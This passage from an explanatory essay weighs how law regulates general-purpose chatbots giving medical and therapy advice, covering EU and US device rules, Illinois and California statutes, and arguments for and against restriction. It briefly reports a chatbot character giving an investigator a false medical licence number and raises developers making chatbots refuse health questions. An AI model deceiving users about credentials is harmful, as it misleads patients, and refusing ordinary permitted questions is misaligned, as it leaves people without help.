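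On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the Garante's decision. Under the GDPR, a company with a main or single base in the EU deals with one lead regulator over data processing that affects several countries. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, while the Garante's case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court held that it should have passed the unfinished case to Ireland (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* points out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, so the ruling does not clear the company of violations.

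The threat of losing a market led OpenAI to change its practices in about a month. The court annulled the fine after about 16 months.

Economists also used the block to study how people respond when they suddenly lose access to a chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared more than 8,000 software developers in Italy, Austria and France on GitHub, a website where programmers store and publish code. They report that, among Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a new software release fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Broader measures of activity did not change significantly, nor did the output of developers who listed no organisation. *Beyond Code* (2025) estimated a smaller immediate fall of 8.7% in a different measure of productivity.

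Meanwhile, Italians searched more for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and more of them used Tor, a network that hides a user's location. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same team, later noted that many employers prohibit such tools on work devices, so people probably used them mainly on private devices and at home. This resembles the worry about hospital bans, but search data can't show what share of users got round the block, and none of these studies looked at doctors.

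### Laws on therapy and licences

American states have passed narrower laws. Illinois has banned AI therapy since August 2025, when its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act took effect. Under the act, only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy. They may use AI for administration and supporting tasks such as preparing notes, but they need written consent to record or transcribe a session for this purpose. They may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make therapeutic decisions or detect emotions, and they must review any treatment plan it drafts. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

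Illinois law prohibits therapists from letting ChatGPT answer a client's messages, but clients can legally ask ChatGPT for help themselves. It is less clear whether OpenAI breaks the law by providing that help. The law targets therapy services and exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, and ChatGPT isn't advertised as a therapist.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars companies that develop or deploy AI from using titles, letters or phrases that imply a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The ban covers both advertising and the chatbot's own output. The boards that license health professionals can enforce it, and each use of a forbidden term counts as a separate violation. The law targets products like Emilie, a chatbot character that gave a Pennsylvania investigator a false medical licence number. It doesn't require the advice to be correct,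 so a chatbot that says it is a computer program can recommend a dangerous dose without breaking this law.

### "Intended purpose" and medical-device law

Medical device law requires evidence of safety, but it covers only some software. In the European Union, a program is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. That intended purpose is determined from the manufacturer's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Two companies could sell the same model, one as a general assistant and the other as a tool that suggests diagnoses, and only the second would need an assessment. An independent body usually has to carry out the assessment if the tool's advice informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment.

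The EU's Court of Justice confirmed the principle in *Brain Products* (2012). It held that a system that recorded electrical activity in the brain was not a medical device if its maker did not intend it for medical use. The principle is practical because a manufacturer can test a product for its intended uses, but not for everything buyers might do with it.

General-purpose chatbots fall outside the regulation because their makers describe them as assistants for anything and disclaim diagnosis. Petersson and colleagues argue that a doctor who uses ChatGPT for clinical reasoning therefore has no legal basis for doing so. They are probably right about what the rules are meant to achieve, but the regulation places most of its duties on manufacturers, and it is less clear which rule the doctor personally breaks.

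American law also depends on intent, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer from a product's design and marketing as well as its stated purpose. Congress has exempted some software that advises health professionals from device rules. To qualify, the software must work from medical information about a patient or similar material, and must not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a professional's decision and let that professional review the basis for its advice instead of relying mainly on the software. In revised guidance from January 2026, which relaxes this a little, the FDA says it generally won't enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that offers a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

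A chatbot that gives doctors referenced advice may fit the exemption, but one whose maker intends it to interpret X-rays does not. Doctors have often missed planted errors in trials, so a busy doctor may not really review the basis for a chatbot's advice. The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients, so the regulatory status of ChatGPT's answers to the public depends on OpenAI's position that it doesn't intend them as diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's separate guidance on wellness products, revised the same month, leaves low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle largely alone.

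Some researchers think that position shouldn't be enough to avoid regulation. Gilbert, Harvey and colleagues (2023) argued in *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* that chatbots used in patient care meet the definition of a medical device, and that they were too unreliable at the time to be approved. Weissman and colleagues (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, showed that models readily gave the kind of advice that would make software a device, even when instructed not to. The argument has grown stronger since, because OpenAI can't easily call health use unintended when it promotes health features, connects ChatGPT to medical records and counts tens of millions of health questions a day.

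One objection to regulating chatbots as medical devices because they answer health questions is that search engines would qualify too, and no company could produce clinical evidence for every question a person might ask. Developers might respond by making their chatbots refuse health questions. Regulating particular functions would avoid these problems. In *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models*, Jialin Liu and Siru Liu (2026) distinguish systems that sustain a health conversation and use personal health data from general-purpose chatbots. They propose certification that gets stricter with risk, reports of harm after launch and independent safety tests. However, the distinction between the two kinds of system is already blurred by ChatGPT, which can connect to users' health records.

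### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act doesn't close the gap, because it also regulates AI according to its intended purpose. AI counts as high-risk under the act if it is, or is a safety component of, a medical device that needs independent assessment. The act also lists certain uses as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document their data, and design for human oversight. A hospital that repurposes a general chatbot for a high-risk use can become the "provider" and take on the developer's duties.

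These duties are not yet in force. An amending law adopted in 2026 delayed them.

| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duty to tell people they are talking to an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses on the act's own list, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

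General-purpose models are already subject to duties such as those on documentation and copyright, and the most capable models have further duties on serious risks. None of these duties requires a company to show that its chatbot gives accurate medical advice. Member states must also set up regulatory sandboxes by August 2027, where developers can test systems under official supervision (Rader and Brownstein, 2026, *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*). A developer that does not consider its chatbot medical would have little reason to apply for a medical sandbox.

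### The case for restriction

People who want tighter limits on general-purpose chatbots in medicine and law usually rely on some version of this argument:

1. Professionals can't delegate their duties of care and judgement to a machine.
2. The harm that chatbots cause is hard to detect.
3. Users can't judge whether an answer is accurate.
4. When neither the user nor anyone else can reliably catch a product's failures, its maker should prove it safe before people depend on it.
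5. Makers of general-purpose chatbots haven't done so for clinical or legal advice, so the law or the employer should keep them out of such work.

The premise about delegation is sound, but a doctor who relies on a laboratory hasn't delegated a duty, provided that relying on the result is reasonable and the doctor makes the decision. The premise therefore supports a rule that a professional must review the output, and it supports a ban only where review can't work, for instance because the nurse has 20 seconds per message. It doesn't apply to patients who consult a chatbot alone, since they owe nobody a professional duty.

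Detecting harm is a bigger problem. Most of the publicly known invented citations came to light because an opponent or a judge looked for them. A patient who stays at home on a chatbot's advice and gets worse may never connect the two, and no doctor has to report it. Benefits are just as hard to see, because nobody files a report when a chatbot recognises appendicitis in time. Poor detection is therefore a strong reason to collect data, but a weaker reason to assume that the unseen effects are harmful overall.

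There is good evidence for the premise that users can't reliably judge a chatbot's accuracy. Members of the public in the British trial were poor at picking out a chatbot's correct suggestions, and doctors often missed errors in drafted messages. Liu and Liu add that about 80 million Americans have limited health literacy. Patients can't judge a doctor's accuracy very well either, so they rely on licensing, training and complaints procedures. The restrictionists' point is that a chatbot has none of these.

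That leaves the burden of proof, which no experiment can settle. Society applies it to drugs and not to books.

### The case against

Opponents first point to people who have no professional to turn to. *AI in Healthcare*, a briefing from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, cites surveys in which half of Americans with mental health issues receive no care, mostly because they can't afford it. A chatbot costs little and is available at night, and some people find it easier to tell a program about something shameful. For people without professional help, the alternative to a chatbot may be a search engine or nothing. The British trial counts against this argument, since a chatbot gave people no advantage over a search engine or a trusted website. But the trial used older models and didn't test whether a chatbot is better than no help.

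A rule that sends every question back to an unaided doctor may also cause harm, because doctors make mistakes too. In the study by Wu and colleagues, many AI systems outscored practising generalists on written specialist questions. Supporters of restrictions can answer that a licensed doctor's mistakes affect only that doctor's patients and that someone can be sued for them, while a fault in a popular model can recur in thousands of conversations on the same day. This is true, but a company can also correct a model's fault everywhere at once, which nobody can do with doctors' mistakes.

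Opponents also predict that bans drive use out of sight. Rader and Brownstein, who work at Boston Children's and helped to run InternalGPT, compare unapproved chatbots to the personal phones with which clinicians photographed wounds before hospitals offered a secure way to share pictures. They conclude that prohibition alone won't work. How much this matters depends on numbers that nobody has. Suppose a ban ends a share *s* of the risky uses, and that secrecy makes each remaining use *k* times as harmful, perhaps because staff no longer ask a colleague to check the answer. The total harm falls if

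(1 − *s*) × *k* < 1

If the ban ends 40% of risky uses, the others would have to become at least 67% more harmful before the ban did more harm than good. If it ends only 10%, an increase of about 11% would be enough. The existence of hidden use is thus no proof that a ban has failed. (The formula ignores the useful work that a ban also stops.)

Finally, opponents of restrictions expect better models to make today's rules obsolete. Invented references have become rare in the best models, and a rule written around ChatGPT's failures in 2023 would be out of date. But newer versions of a model have not always been safer in medical tests, and they can lose safeguards that earlier versions had. Rapid change is a good reason to set review dates and repeat the tests, but it doesn't show which rule should apply in the meantime.

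Moving fast also has risks. Rader and Brownstein cite the English health service's data platform, run by the American company Palantir. The service credits the platform with about 110,000 additional patients treated in operating theatres, but roughly 60,000 patients withdrew their records in about four months of 2026, and a parliamentary committee recommended preparing to drop it. A hospital that introduced a useful chatbot without explaining it to patients could get a similar reaction.

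### Facts and values

Better data would narrow several of these disputes. Researchers could measure how many staff stop using chatbots after a ban and how many switch to using them on their phones. They could also randomly offer a current chatbot to some people on a waiting list, then compare missed emergencies and unnecessary visits in the two groups. If the chatbot group clearly did better, most supporters of restrictions would have to soften their position on patients' use. If it did worse, the argument that chatbots help people with poor access to care would be much weaker.

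Other disagreements would remain whatever a trial found. Suppose a chatbot correctly sends 50 people to hospital who would otherwise have stayed at home, and wrongly reassures five who would have gone. Someone who counts outcomes would call that a success. Someone else might object that the company wronged the five by giving them false advice, whereas nobody would have wronged the 50 by offering them nothing. Device regulators lean towards the second view, since they hold a manufacturer responsible for the harm its product does but hold nobody responsible when a product never reaches the market.

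People also differ over how far to protect adults from their own choices. A well-informed patient who wants a chatbot's opinion has a strong claim to it, but the claim is weaker if the patient is 15, is psychotic or wrongly believes that the chatbot holds a licence. California makes sure that people aren't deceived about whom they are talking to and leaves the choice to them, while Illinois removes one option from the market regardless of what the buyer knows.

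The Hastings Center's briefing also raises the question of whether some care should stay human even if a machine does it equally well. A client may want a therapist to have understood the death of a dog, not just to have sent the right words about it. That wish doesn't rest on a mistake about accuracy, and better models wouldn't satisfy it, although they might well satisfy another client who only wanted to sleep that night.
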